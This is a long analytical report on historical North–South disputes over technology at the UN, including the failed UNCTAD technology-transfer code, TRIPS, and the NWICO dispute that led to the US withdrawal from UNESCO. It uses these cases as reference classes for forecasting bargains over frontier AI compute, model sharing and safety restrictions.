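# Past North–South conflicts over information technology and what they predict for frontier AI governance

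## The North–South dispute over technology and how past cases can support a forecast

Since the 1970s, developing countries have repeatedly sought a larger share of, and more say over, technologies that a few rich states and companies hold. They have argued over news agencies, computers, satellites and the internet, mostly in United Nations bodies and usually as a bloc. Some disputes ended in working agreements and others in drafts that governments never adopted. The dispute over news ended with the United States withdrawing from UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. Governments now face a similar argument over artificial intelligence, and the outcomes of the earlier disputes are the best available evidence on how it may go.

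### North, South and the Group of 77

"North" means the richer industrial states and "South" the developing ones. The terms describe political groups and only loosely match geography, so Australia and New Zealand belong to the North. States can also move from one group to the other. The Republic of Korea signed the Group of 77's *Joint Declaration of the Seventy-Seven Developing Countries* (1964), then left the group after joining the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich industrial economies, in 1996. Mexico had done the same in 1994, according to the Paris chapter of the Group of 77.

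The Group of 77 (G77), the South's negotiating bloc at the UN, grew out of a grievance about trade. *UNCTAD at 50* (Toye, 2014) begins its account with the Havana Charter of 1948, a treaty for an International Trade Organization that would have allowed poorer countries to protect new industries, with the organisation's prior approval. Fifty-three states signed it, but the US Congress never approved it and only Liberia ratified it. That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an interim deal among 23 countries that many poor states regarded as "a rich man's club". Meanwhile, as decolonisation progressed, UN membership rose from 60 to 99 between 1955 and 1960, and the United States could no longer count on a majority in the General Assembly.

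The new majority of developing countries got its conference in March 1964, when the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) opened in Geneva with 120 countries and more than 4,000 delegates. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch ran it. The developing countries at first voted as a bloc on every resolution. This startled the industrial states but achieved little, because a state that loses a vote can still refuse to grant the concession. When the developing countries forced a vote on creating a new trade body, the industrial states warned that they would not cooperate with a body they had not agreed to. Richard Gardner, who negotiated for the United States, argued that the six countries with 70 per cent of world trade should not have to submit to one country, one vote.

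Prebisch put together a compromise. UNCTAD would become a permanent institution with its own secretariat, outside New York, and blocs of countries would negotiate instead of deciding by simple majority vote. The developing countries were angry at giving up the voting system that served them well in the Assembly, but they accepted the compromise, and on 15 June 1964 they issued the Joint Declaration that founded the G77.

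The Group of 77 has kept its original name but now has 134 members. Its chair rotates yearly among regions. A United Nations (2014) article for the group's fiftieth anniversary described it as "a kind of trade union of the poor", held together more by shared weakness than by ideology. Its members differ greatly in income and political system. China backs the group and has helped to fund it since 1994 but does not consider itself a member, so the group issues official statements as "the Group of 77 and China".

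Technology has been on the Group of 77's agenda throughout its history. In the *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), adopted in New York on 25 September, the group's foreign ministers said that the inequities that led to its founding persist, and they listed the technological system alongside trade and finance.

### Who has the votes and who has the technology

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. All of the G77's members except Palestine, an observer, can vote, so the group and China together hold about 69 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds that the UN Charter requires for important questions. Assembly decisions are binding on the UN's own budget and internal arrangements but are recommendations on nearly everything else, so the Assembly cannot oblige a company to license a chip design, or a government to make it do so.

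The money comes largely from elsewhere. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) fixes each state's share of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027, broadly by capacity to pay:

| Payer | Share of the regular budget |
|---|---|
| United States | 22% (the maximum rate) |
| China | 20% |
| G77 members other than China, together | about 11% |
| All other states, together | about 47% |

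The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). A state on the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent therefore owes around $34,500 for the year and the United States around $760 million, though each has one vote.

A large payer can withhold its money or leave. The United States stopped paying the UN altogether in 2025, and by 30 September 2026 it owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) gives the Service's figure for the debt to the regular budget as a further $1.31 billion, more than a third of one year's budget. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, including UNCTAD, where the G77 began.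 The Federal Register published his memorandum as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Neither the debt nor the withdrawals arose from a dispute over technology in particular. Part of the peacekeeping debt stems from a cap that Congress set in 1994, and the memorandum rests on US interests in general. But any UN agreement on AI would have to work with a leading technology holder that has recently shown how readily it will stop paying and withdraw.

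The old division, in which the South had the votes and the North had the money, has also weakened. China now pays almost as much as the United States, and the bloc, including China, covers about 31 per cent of the budget. Chinese and American companies build most of the leading AI models, whereas in the disputes of the 1970s and 1980s the technology holders were almost all on one side.

### Frontier AI and the three disputes

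Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Training and using a model both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, so they can refuse or cut off a customer. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot take open weights back once others have copied them, but they are of limited use to a country without the compute to run them.

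Three disputes follow from this arrangement.

- Compute access: who may buy advanced chips, where the data centres go, and on what terms poorer countries can use them.
- Model sharing: whether the companies and states that hold the best models should release weights, or otherwise let the South use and adapt those models.
- Safety restrictions: whether limits on releasing, exporting or using a powerful model protect everyone from a real danger, or mainly protect the lead of those who already have it.

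The issues of sharing and safety overlap, because a government that publishes a model's weights to meet a demand for sharing gives up most of its power to restrict that model later on safety grounds.

### Bargains and the four success tests

A bargain is an agreement in which each side gives up something it could have withheld. The Geneva compromise of 1964 was a bargain because the South gave up majority voting in the new body and the North gave up its opposition to an independent one. A resolution that a majority passes over the technology holders' objections is not a bargain, because the holders have given up nothing. A donation is not a bargain either if the donor can end it at will and asks for nothing in return.

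Four questions can be used to judge whether a bargain succeeded, as an invented case illustrates. Six states own all the aircraft that can map underground water, and forty dry countries want the maps. The forty drop a planned ban on foreign survey flights and open their airports in return for a promise of free surveys. All six owners ratify the bargain, but in the fourth year the one with half of the aircraft withdraws, while the other five continue.

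| Test | What counts as a yes | The invented water-mapping treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Was it concluded? | The parties adopted a text and it took effect | Yes |
| Did the technology holders join and stay? | The states or companies with most of the technology accepted the obligations and did not leave | No: the largest owner left in year four |
| Did it deliver measurable access? | The South got something countable that it lacked before, because of the agreement | Yes: 26 of the 40 countries have maps, up from three |
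| Did it last ten years? | The parties still applied its main terms a decade after it took effect | Yes, among the remaining owners |

The treaty passes three of the four tests. The most useful fact about it is that it kept working at reduced scale without its biggest member, and a single verdict of success or failure would hide this.

The first test requires an agreement to have taken effect because a signature alone commits a state to little. The Havana Charter fails this test, with 53 signatures and one ratification. The ten-year mark is a convention, chosen because it outlasts any one US presidency. For AI, lasting ten years may overstate an agreement's worth, since a guaranteed supply of one generation of chips could be worth little long before then.

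A harder problem for the third test is that pressure can produce concessions outside the agreement under negotiation. In January 1963 it became certain that the Geneva conference would take place. The next month the International Monetary Fund announced a facility to lend to countries whose export earnings had dropped, an idea it had resisted for ten years. Toye calls this a catalytic effect and attributes it to competition, because the existing institutions wanted to show that Prebisch's remedies were unnecessary. Poor countries gained a source of credit, and the proposal that had prompted it became easier to turn down. Counting only concluded treaties would miss both results, so such concessions should be recorded beside the four scores, but a failed negotiation should still be scored as a failure.

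### From past cases to a forecast

The basic method is one forecasters use for anything with a history, from election results to building costs. They find past cases that resemble the new one (the reference class), count how often each outcome occurred (the base rate), and then move the estimate up or down for the ways the new case differs.

If three of ten comparable disputes had ended in a bargain that passed all four tests, the starting estimate for the next one would be 30 per cent. If none of five had, the raw count would give an estimate of zero, which is too confident for five cases. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so *s* successes in *n* cases give an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The corrected estimate is one in seven, or about 14 per cent, for none in five, and 33 per cent for three in ten.

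Most of the judgement goes into adjusting the forecast for differences between past cases and the present. For example, China now holds much of the technology and also works with the G77. This could make sharing more likely if Chinese and American developers compete for users in the South, but it could also split the South between two suppliers. A forecaster should name the difference, say whether it raises or lowers the forecast, and look for past cases that varied in the same respect. If the South did better in past disputes with rival suppliers than in disputes with a single one, that gap gives a rough size for the adjustment. If no past case varied in that way, the adjustment is a guess and should stay small.

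The small number of past cases seriously limits any forecast based on them. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so a forecast can separate "unlikely" from "likely" but not 30 per cent from 40.

The cases also influenced one another, so ten disputes provide less evidence than ten independent ones would. The same bloc brought similar demands to one body after another, and its opponents remembered how the last round had ended. The United Nations article notes that many of the concrete proposals in the New International Economic Order, the G77's 1974 programme for rebuilding the world economy on fairer terms, had not changed since 1964. If the outcomes of *n* cases have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent cases. At a modest correlation of 0.3, ten cases carry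 less information than three independent ones. Nobody can measure ρ for diplomatic history, but it is surely above zero.

Analysts may also be tempted to choose analogies that suit their conclusions and present them as lessons of history. Someone who expects a rupture over AI will think of the UNESCO dispute, and someone who wants a treaty will think of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The usual protection is to fix the list of cases and the tests before scoring anything, and to score inconvenient cases in the same way. This helps only in part, because the list itself leans towards well-publicised conflicts, while quiet cooperation, such as engineers in one country training engineers in another, left few records.

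A set of cases drawn only from information technology would contain almost no evidence of how states bargain when they face a common danger. In the disputes over news, computers, satellites and the internet, the South wanted something that the North had, and the two sides seldom shared a danger. If talks failed, the technology holders mostly carried on as before. Negotiations over AI safety restrictions may be different, because a dangerous model, or the knowledge of how to build one, could do harm far from the country that released it.

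The spread of nuclear weapons, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the sharing of influenza virus samples supply some of what the information technology cases lack. In all three, the technology holders needed the South's restraint or cooperation, so the South had more to bargain with than its votes. These cases match AI less well in other ways, partly because governments can count warheads and refrigerant plants far more easily than copies of a file. They also apply only to the extent that both sides believe the danger is real. Many governments in the South may not believe that AI is dangerous, or may not accept the word of the countries that hold the technology.

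## The New International Economic Order and the failed code on technology transfer

### The oil shock and the resolutions of 1974

In September 1973 the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of states outside the American and Soviet alliances, met in Algiers and outlined a "new international economic order" with more economic self-reliance and national control over natural resources and foreign investment. The next month Arab exporters cut off oil to countries that backed Israel in the October war, and OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, began raising prices steeply. Producing governments' revenue per barrel rose from $1.99 before the war to more than $10 by the end of 1974, according to Time's *Faisal and Oil Driving Toward a New World Order*, and the 13 OPEC countries earned $112 billion that year.

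Northern governments now had a reason to negotiate. Gosovic and Ruggie, in *On the creation of a new international economic order*, describe how the G77 used OPEC as its main political instrument against the industrial countries, while OPEC used the G77 to seek long-term changes that it could not win in talks about oil alone. The bloc held together even though poor oil importers also paid the higher price. In the spring of 1974, some rich states tried and failed to make the harm to those importers the main subject of a special session of the General Assembly.

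The session ended on 1 May 1974 with two resolutions. Resolution 3201, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order* (1974), includes access for developing countries to modern science and technology among its principles. Resolution 3202, the programme of action, calls for two international codes of conduct, one on technology transfer and one on transnational corporations. The South soon extended the programme to news by demanding a new information order.

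The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, and the developed countries then recorded many reservations. Gosovic and Ruggie point out that each substantive section of the programme opens with the phrase "all efforts should be made", which helped some developed governments to accept it.

The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States followed in December. Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, had proposed it at UNCTAD's 1972 conference in Santiago, and by early 1974 most participants expected a consensus. But the oil shock had raised the developing countries' ambitions, and after the special session they took a harder line on natural resources and foreign investment, which the major industrial states would not accept.

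The Assembly adopted the Charter on 12 December 1974 by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974) shows that Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain abstained. None of the seven largest Western economies voted in favour, though Australia, Finland, New Zealand and Sweden did. China's delegate voted for the Charter but warned that on adoption it would be "only a text on paper".

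Article 13 of the UN General Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States* gives every state a right to benefit from advances in science and technology. It asks all states to help developing countries gain access to these advances, with regard for the legitimate interests of those who hold, supply and receive the technology. Its last paragraph asks states to work towards internationally accepted "guidelines or regulations" for technology transfer. That wording left open whether the rules would be binding, and negotiators at UNCTAD spent the next decade arguing about it.

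The 1974 texts were not bargains, but they set the agenda for talks in which the technology holders would have to give something up.

### What the UNCTAD code would have done

A company that wants to use another's technology usually buys a licence, a contract that permits the use of a patent or unpatented know-how for a fee. Sellers often added conditions, such as requiring the buyer to hand back any improvements, buy parts only from the seller, or stay out of foreign markets. Developing countries argued that their firms accepted such terms because they had little bargaining power. The STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD Committee on Transfer of Technology* describes how the work of UNCTAD's committee on the subject led to the code negotiations.

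The negotiating conference opened in Geneva in October 1978 and produced successive versions of UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology*. The 1980 version records the position after the third session, and the 1983 version records it after the fifth. The secretariat compiled the last full draft, the 1985 version, when the sixth session closed on 5 June. In that draft, square brackets enclose the disputed words, and asterisks show whether the G77, Group B (the Western industrial states) or Group D (the Soviet bloc) sponsored them.

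By 1985 the negotiators had agreed on most of the text. They defined technology transfer as the transfer of systematic knowledge for making a product, applying a process or providing a service, and excluded the mere sale of goods. They accepted that states could screen and register licence contracts. Sellers would disclose any health, safety or environmental risks they knew of. Rich governments would give developing countries the "freest and fullest possible access" to technology that private owners did not control, but would ease access to private technology only "to the extent practicable". The committee overseeing the code could not act as a tribunal or judge particular transactions.

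Chapter 4, the centre of the code, listed 14 licensing practices that parties should avoid. The groups had agreed the full wording of four, including exclusive dealing and payments for expired patents. Another eight were nearly complete. For most of these, the remaining dispute was whether to ban all such restrictions, as the G77 wanted, or only "unreasonable" or "undue" ones, as Group B wanted. The groups had no common wording for export restrictions or for restrictions that continue after a contract ends. The G77 had also proposed adding six practices, such as limits on production volume and contracts of excessive length, which the president of the conference offered to postpone to a later review.

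The other main disputes concerned the code's legal force, dealings inside a single company, and the law that would govern contracts.

- **Legal force.** The G77 wanted a legally binding instrument, and Group B wanted "guidelines". The president proposed "universally acceptable recommendations", with a conference five years later to review the code, including its legal nature.
- **Parents and subsidiaries.** Group B wanted restrictions between a parent company and its subsidiary to be normally acceptable, unless they abused a dominant market position. The G77 wanted to judge them by the laws and development policies of the country receiving the technology. A company that could escape the code by opening a subsidiary instead of selling a licence would have had an easy way round it.
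- **Applicable law and disputes.** The G77 would have let the parties choose the governing law only if the buyer's country allowed a choice, and only in keeping with the code's aims. The president's text let them choose freely, subject to national rules that no contract can override. Disputes caused less trouble. The compromise drafts provided for direct negotiation or conciliation, then arbitration if both sides consented.

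### One export clause under each text

Suppose a Kenyan firm licenses a pump design from a German company, and the contract forbids it to sell the pumps outside Kenya. The German company holds a patent on the pump in Uganda and has given a Tanzanian firm an exclusive licence. In Zambia it has no patent and no licensee, but part of the know-how is still secret. The competing drafts treat the ban differently in each market.

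| Market closed to the Kenyan firm | G77 text | Group B text | President's compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda (German patent) | Ban not allowed | Ban allowed | Ban allowed |
| Tanzania (exclusive licensee) | Ban not allowed | Ban allowed | Ban allowed |
| Zambia (secret know-how only) | Ban not allowed | Ban allowed | Ban not allowed, unless the seller shows another legitimate interest |

The G77's version of the export item had no exceptions, though its introduction to the chapter left room to argue that a clause served the code's objectives in a particular case. Group B's exception for secret know-how was broad, because licences commonly include knowledge that the seller keeps confidential. The president's text kept the exceptions for patents and exclusive licences but dropped the one for secrecy. In this example, that compromise would have gained the G77 one of the three markets.

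If the German company owned the Kenyan firm, Group B's text would normally have allowed the whole ban. The G77 would have asked whether the ban was consistent with Kenyan law and with Kenya's declared policy on, say, exports of manufactured goods.

### The breakdown of June 1985

The conference broke down over the question of ownership. Raghavan (1985) reported in *United Nations*, a news dispatch from Geneva, that in the last week delegates set aside the other issues and worked through two nights on chapter 4. Under their tentative formula, restrictive practices between related companies would not count as "inappropriate" if they complied with the receiving country's national laws and declared development policies. The OECD group would not accept it, and the delegates gave up at 4 a.m. on Saturday 1 June. G77 sources told Raghavan that the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States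 had been the hard-liners. This is one side's account, but the draft of 31 May supports its substance, since the last phrase of the formula is still in brackets.

One participant told Raghavan that each country would now have to take its own measures against transnational corporations, as Brazil was already doing with computers. The participant thought companies might want a common code once conflicting national laws became a nuisance.

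Consultations went on for years without result. In 1993 the General Assembly repeated an earlier finding by UNCTAD's members that the conditions for full agreement did not exist, and it asked for a report on the state of the discussion. In the resulting report, *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995), UNCTAD's secretary-general traced the deadlock over chapter 4 of the draft code to two ways of judging a licence term. Under the competition test, a term is objectionable if it harms competition in the relevant market, and under the development test, if it holds back the economic and technological development of the buyer's country.

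The same contract can pass one test and fail the other. If a dozen pump makers compete in East Africa, keeping one small Kenyan firm out of Uganda hardly affects competition, so the export ban passes the competition test. It may still fail the development test, because Kenya loses the exports and its firm never grows large enough to improve the design.

The secretary-general wrote that by 1995 the trade agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, had settled the matter in favour of the competition test. He also argued that circumstances had changed since the 1970s, as many developing countries had relaxed their controls on licence contracts to attract foreign investment. He recommended that governments either formally suspend the talks or close them and publish the results so far.

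### The parallel code on transnational corporations

The other code that the 1974 programme called for had its roots in Chile. In a 1972 speech to the General Assembly, President Salvador Allende condemned ITT, an American company, for interfering in his country's politics. The UN set up a Centre on Transnational Corporations, which began work in November 1975, and negotiations on a comprehensive code started in the late 1970s.

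Sauvant (2015), a former official of the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, describes in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* a code that was to cover both the duties of companies and their treatment by host governments. Developing countries mainly wanted control over the companies. Developed countries wanted to make transnational corporations respectable at a time of worldwide criticism, and some of them wanted control too. In principle, this was a better basis for a bargain than the technology code had, since companies stood to gain protection in return for accepting duties.

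The talks still ended without agreement in 1993, as governments were liberalising their investment rules, according to *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016) by the Institute for Human Rights and Business. Countries that competed for foreign factories were already offering companies much of the protection that the code would have given them in exchange for accepting duties. The report also notes that the OECD, the International Labour Organization and UNCTAD each completed their own instrument on corporate conduct, all of which were voluntary.

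### Testing the explanations

Developing countries lost leverage after the debt crisis began in August 1982, when Mexico told its creditors that it could not service its debts. Many others soon needed rescheduling and loans from the International Monetary Fund, and the governments they were negotiating against at UNCTAD strongly influenced those decisions. Oil prices were also falling, so the threat behind the 1974 resolutions had faded.

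The chronology partly supports this explanation. The dispute over binding force began before the debt crisis, so debt did not cause the original deadlock, but the G77's position softened afterward. The bloc's formal text says that parties "shall" refrain from the listed practices, while its working paper of May 1985 says only that they "should" avoid them, and by the final night the bloc was considering a special rule for subsidiaries. The North rejected milder terms than the G77 had first proposed, as one would expect if the South had nothing left to withhold. Debt also changed what Southern governments wanted, since a country short of foreign currency has reason to accept a foreign company's conditions. In SUNS (1991), a Geneva news service, the G77's spokesman was still defending the code while citing the financial constraints on Third World countries.

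Geoffrey Oldham, whose recollections appear in the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD III Santiago*, said the impasse arose partly because the G77 wanted a mandatory code and Group B a voluntary one, "if it was going to exist at all". The Pugwash movement, an international network of scientists, offered its own draft to break the impasse, but that was also rejected. The demand for a binding code certainly delayed the negotiations, but it does not explain why they failed on the final night. By then the president's text already offered recommendations rather than binding rules, and the talks broke down over subsidiaries.

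In 1980 the same blocs agreed in UNCTAD on a voluntary set of principles on restrictive business practices. Its section on agreements between rival firms exempts companies under common control, and in May 1985 Group B proposed judging licence terms by that section and the one after it. The North accepted a voluntary text that left corporate groups largely alone, and it later pressed for a binding one in TRIPS, where the obligations protected its companies. It refused a rule, even a voluntary one, that subjected a parent's dealings with its subsidiary to the host country's development policy.

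At the 1972 conference in Santiago, G77 members who wanted more trade and aid disagreed with members who blamed imperialism for poverty, according to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*. Still, the drafts show that the G77 submitted joint texts to the end, and the hard-liners' stand in 1985 suggests that the other side also had internal differences.

The more important division was between the bloc's position in Geneva and its members' conduct at home. Gosovic and Ruggie observed that countries could be united in global talks and still act separately in bilateral dealings. Thailand voted for the Charter in 1974, then told the Assembly that Thai law barred the nationalisation of approved foreign enterprises, and that more than 500 prospective foreign investors had applied the previous year. A company that disliked one country's licensing rules could therefore look for a country with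 less demanding ones, whatever position the bloc had taken.

**Forum-shifting.** In September 1986, fifteen months after negotiations on the code broke down, governments opened the Uruguay Round of trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, with intellectual property on the agenda. The new talks help explain why nobody revived the code, though they began too late to explain its collapse. According to SUNS (1989), Luis Luna of Colombia, speaking for the G77, complained that the industrial countries should be finishing the code instead of concentrating on intellectual property.

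The trade talks gave the North bargaining power it had lacked at UNCTAD. Correa (2025), in *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement*, writes that developing countries at first feared the agreement would freeze the rich countries' lead in science and technology. They agreed to negotiate when developed countries made clear that without the agreement there would be no concessions on farm goods and textiles, which mattered greatly to developing countries. Correa adds that some authors ask whether this was negotiation or coercion. In either case, the North wanted new rules and had something to offer in exchange. At UNCTAD the G77 had been asking companies to give up profitable contract terms, and after the oil shock faded it could offer little in return.

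The Geneva talks failed on their last night over the question of subsidiaries. The South's loss of leverage best explains why the North could accept that failure. Of the four explanations, division within the G77 has the least support.

### What survived

TRIPS came into force with the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 1 January 1995. Unlike the draft code, it binds its members, and a member government can bring a complaint that may lead to trade sanctions.

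| Test | UNCTAD technology code | UN code on transnational corporations | TRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded? | No | No | Yes |
| Technology holders joined and stayed? | No | No | Yes |
| Measurable access for the South? | No | No | Not shown |
| Lasted ten years? | No | No | Yes |

A few of the code's ideas passed into TRIPS. Article 40 recognises that some licence terms can restrain trade and impede the spread of technology, and lets governments act against terms that harm competition. It gives three examples, each corresponding to an item on the code's list of 14: exclusive claims on the buyer's improvements, bans on challenging a patent, and forced package deals. UNCTAD's secretary-general described Article 40's provisions as the first rules on restrictive licensing in a binding international instrument. Governments may list other practices in their national laws, but Article 40 does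 not cover a term that harms only development.

Article 66.2 also resembles a provision in the draft code. Chapter 6 of the code said that developed countries "should" encourage their enterprises, and try to give them incentives, to build up the technological capabilities of firms in developing countries. Article 66.2 says that developed countries "shall" provide such incentives, but in exchange it covers only the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable states.

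The duty has produced many reports but little measurable technology transfer. It requires governments to offer incentives, and a government can comply even if no company responds. Developed members have had to report each year since 2003 on what they do, but neither the agreement nor the reporting rules define technology transfer, so a report can list a short training course alongside a licence for a factory process. A WTO working group on trade and technology transfer, created in 2001, remains a forum for discussion. Its members disagree about priorities, and it has no power to negotiate new commitments.

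TRIPS gave the least developed countries until 2006 to apply most of its rules, partly because they needed time to create a viable technological base. WTO members have since extended the deadline three times, most recently to July 2034. The extensions give these countries useful freedom to copy, but they also suggest that most still lack the base that Article 66.2 was supposed to help them build.

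## The New World Information and Communication Order and the US withdrawal from UNESCO

The New World Information and Communication Order (NWICO) was a programme for changing who gathered and carried the world's news. Developing countries pursued it from 1976, mainly at UNESCO. They applied the argument that the G77 was making about trade and technology licences to journalism. They obtained a declaration, a much-discussed report and a small aid fund. The United States, which paid a quarter of UNESCO's budget, left the organisation at the end of 1984. Britain and Singapore left a year later.

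### Free flow and balanced flow

In the 1970s four Western agencies supplied most international news: the Associated Press and United Press International in the United States, Reuters in Britain, and Agence France-Presse in France. Cong (2022), in *Contesting Freedom of Information*, writes that the four also controlled the news that passed between developing countries. A newspaper in Lagos that wanted a report on an election in Lima would normally have bought it from an agency in London, Paris or New York. Transmission charges reinforced the pattern, since a message from New Delhi to London cost much less than one from New Delhi to Kabul.

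At least 80 per cent of the world's news, films and broadcast programmes travelled from North to South, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Global Media development 1940s–1970s* (2025). The South also had little equipment. A 1962 study found two radios for every 100 people in Africa, compared with more than 70 in the United States.

Developing countries objected to the content as well. Northern editors wanted news of unusual events, so the agencies reported coups and earthquakes and passed over slower changes, such as the spread of schooling.

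The dispute set two principles against each other. Free flow requires only that governments not obstruct news as it crosses borders. Balanced flow also requires action to give every country the means to report on itself and reach audiences abroad. That action could mean building news agencies and training reporters in the South, which is compatible with free flow, or restricting the agencies that already dominated, which is not. Most of the later quarrels were about which of these the supporters of balance had in mind.

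The South had a strong case about the concentration of news agencies. Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's information minister, argued that freedom of information had become the freedom of those who already controlled the media. A correspondent in Nairobi costs an agency about the same whether it has ten subscribers or a thousand, so a new agency with few customers cannot match an established one's prices. This leaves readers with practical access to only four sources, although they have a legal right to many.

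Northern governments accepted similar reasoning at home. In 1945 American antitrust law forced the Associated Press to open its membership to rival newspapers. The North also applied the principle of free flow selectively. The commission that UNESCO later appointed to study the subject observed that scientific and industrial knowledge rarely flowed freely, because rich countries protected it with patents and export controls.

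### From New Delhi to the 1978 declaration

In March 1976 a Non-Aligned symposium in Tunis called for the decolonisation of information. In July the movement's information ministers met in New Delhi and formally established a pool of news agencies that had begun exchanging reports the year before. A month later the Colombo summit declared that a new order in information was "as vital as a new international economic order".

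*The New World Information and Communication Order*, by the Finnish communication scholar Kaarle Nordenstreng, gives the fullest chronology. Nordenstreng helped negotiate one of the UNESCO texts and sympathised with the programme, so his account is close to the events and hostile to the Western publishers.

Publishers had organised against UNESCO before the ministers met. In 1974 a group of experts in Bogotá recommended policies to widen access to the mass media and use the media for education. According to Mercè Díez, the experts did not propose state monopolies, but associations of media owners still saw the recommendations as a threat to press freedom and private business, and campaigned against the intergovernmental meeting that followed.

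The Soviet Union had meanwhile proposed a UNESCO declaration on the mass media. A 1975 draft made states responsible for the international activities of all media under their jurisdiction. Under such a clause, the Soviet government could have complained to the US government about a Washington Post article, and the US government would have had to answer for a newspaper it had no legal power to control. Syria wanted states to do their utmost to influence even media outside their direct jurisdiction. Some developing countries also wanted governments to have the right to demand corrections to reports that harmed their national prestige.

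Eastern and Southern governments passed the draft by majority vote at a preparatory meeting, and it went to UNESCO's General Conference in Nairobi in 1976. Western governments lobbied hard against it. UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, helped avoid a split by appointing a commission on communication problems, and the conference postponed the declaration for two years.

Some American officials thought the United States should bargain. A report for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1977 began, "Whether we like it or not, there will be a 'New World Information Order'". At the 1978 General Conference in Paris, the American delegate, John Reinhardt, offered help with regional training centres for journalists and with satellite communications for rural areas. People called the offer a "Marshall Plan" for telecommunications.

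Three weeks later the conference adopted the Mass Media Declaration by consensus. It called for a free flow of information and for wider and better balanced dissemination, and it promised developing countries technical and economic aid. It asked the media to carry the views of people who felt misrepresented, but it did not make states responsible for the media or give governments a right to demand corrections.

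The South gave up clauses that its majority could have passed, while the North offered aid and accepted a declaration it would have preferred to see dropped. The bargain was loose, since neither the declaration nor the offer of aid was legally binding. The Washington Post still complained that the text condoned the idea that governments may "call the media tune".

### The MacBride report and the 1980 conference

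Seán MacBride, an Irish politician and Nobel peace laureate, chaired the commission that M'Bow had appointed. Its 16 members included an American, a Soviet journalist and the Colombian novelist Gabriel García Márquez. Their report, *Many Voices, One World*, which UNESCO published in 1980, contained 82 recommendations.

Many of these recommendations were meant to build capacity in developing countries. The commission urged them to adopt national communication policies, strengthen their news agencies and broadcasters, and train more journalists. It also asked for aid and lower international transmission rates. To protect the press from governments, it called for an end to censorship and for journalists to have access to official and unofficial sources, including political opponents. The most disputed recommendations were aimed at curbing private power by limiting concentrated media ownership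 and reducing dependence on advertising.

The American member, Elie Abel, objected to the report's treatment of commercial media. The Soviet member, Sergei Losev, complained that the report had eroded the position of developing countries, partly because it described communication as an individual right as well as a collective one.

The 1980 General Conference in Belgrade adopted a resolution by consensus, with the United States taking part, that listed 11 considerations on which a new order "could be based". They include removing the harmful effects of "public or private" monopolies, freedom of the press, and a freedom for journalists that is "inseparable from responsibility". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued in *The U.S. and UNESCO at a Crossroads* that the new order included little about state-controlled media. The reference to public monopolies partly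 meets that objection, since it covers state broadcasters, but few of the governments that supported the resolution broke up their own.

The conference also set up the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC) to finance projects in poorer countries. Reinhardt's offer had led to the programme, which moved the argument from principles to equipment and training, where the North was more willing to help.

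### The press-freedom objection

In May 1981, independent news organisations from about 20 countries met in the French village of Talloires. The World Press Freedom Committee, which American publishers had founded to oppose the new order, helped to organise the conference. In the Declaration of Talloires, the delegates called on UNESCO and other intergovernmental bodies to stop trying to regulate news content or write rules for the press. They opposed licensing journalists and any international code of journalistic ethics, and pledged to help build up the media of developing countries.

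The fear of licensing arose from proposals to protect journalists in dangerous places by having a government or UN body give them a special status and an identity card. The issuer would have to decide who counted as a journalist, and could withdraw the card from a reporter who caused embarrassment. The MacBride commission declined to propose special protection because it might lead to licensing, but critics continued to attribute the idea to UNESCO. The Heritage Foundation's *UNESCO, Where Culture Becomes Propaganda* asserted that part of UNESCO's budget helped promote proposals to license journalists and censor Western news services.

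Words such as "balanced", "objective" and "responsible" raise the same problem, because someone has to judge whether a report meets the standard. Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary of state under President Reagan, said the United States opposed any reading of the new order that would "make governments the arbiters of content".

The objection was more convincing because some of the programme's supporters censored their own press, and governments like these would in practice have decided what a responsible press could publish. The Soviet Union, which sponsored the original declaration, was one of them. India was another. When the Non-Aligned ministers met in New Delhi in July 1976, Indira Gandhi's government was ruling by emergency decree and censoring newspapers. Vidya Charan Shukla, the information minister who dismissed free flow as 19th-century liberalism, was in charge of that censorship.

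The programme's defenders replied that a government can censor whether or not it has a communication policy, so planning a national news agency does not amount to controlling the news. Nordenstreng goes further, claiming that no Third World dictator used the new order as an excuse to suppress the media. The claim is hard to test, and dictators seldom needed an excuse to censor. Cong admits that advocates paid little attention to repression by Southern governments because they concentrated on Western domination. One exception was B. G. Verghese, the Indian member of the MacBride commission, who argued that countries needed free and balanced communication at home as much as abroad.

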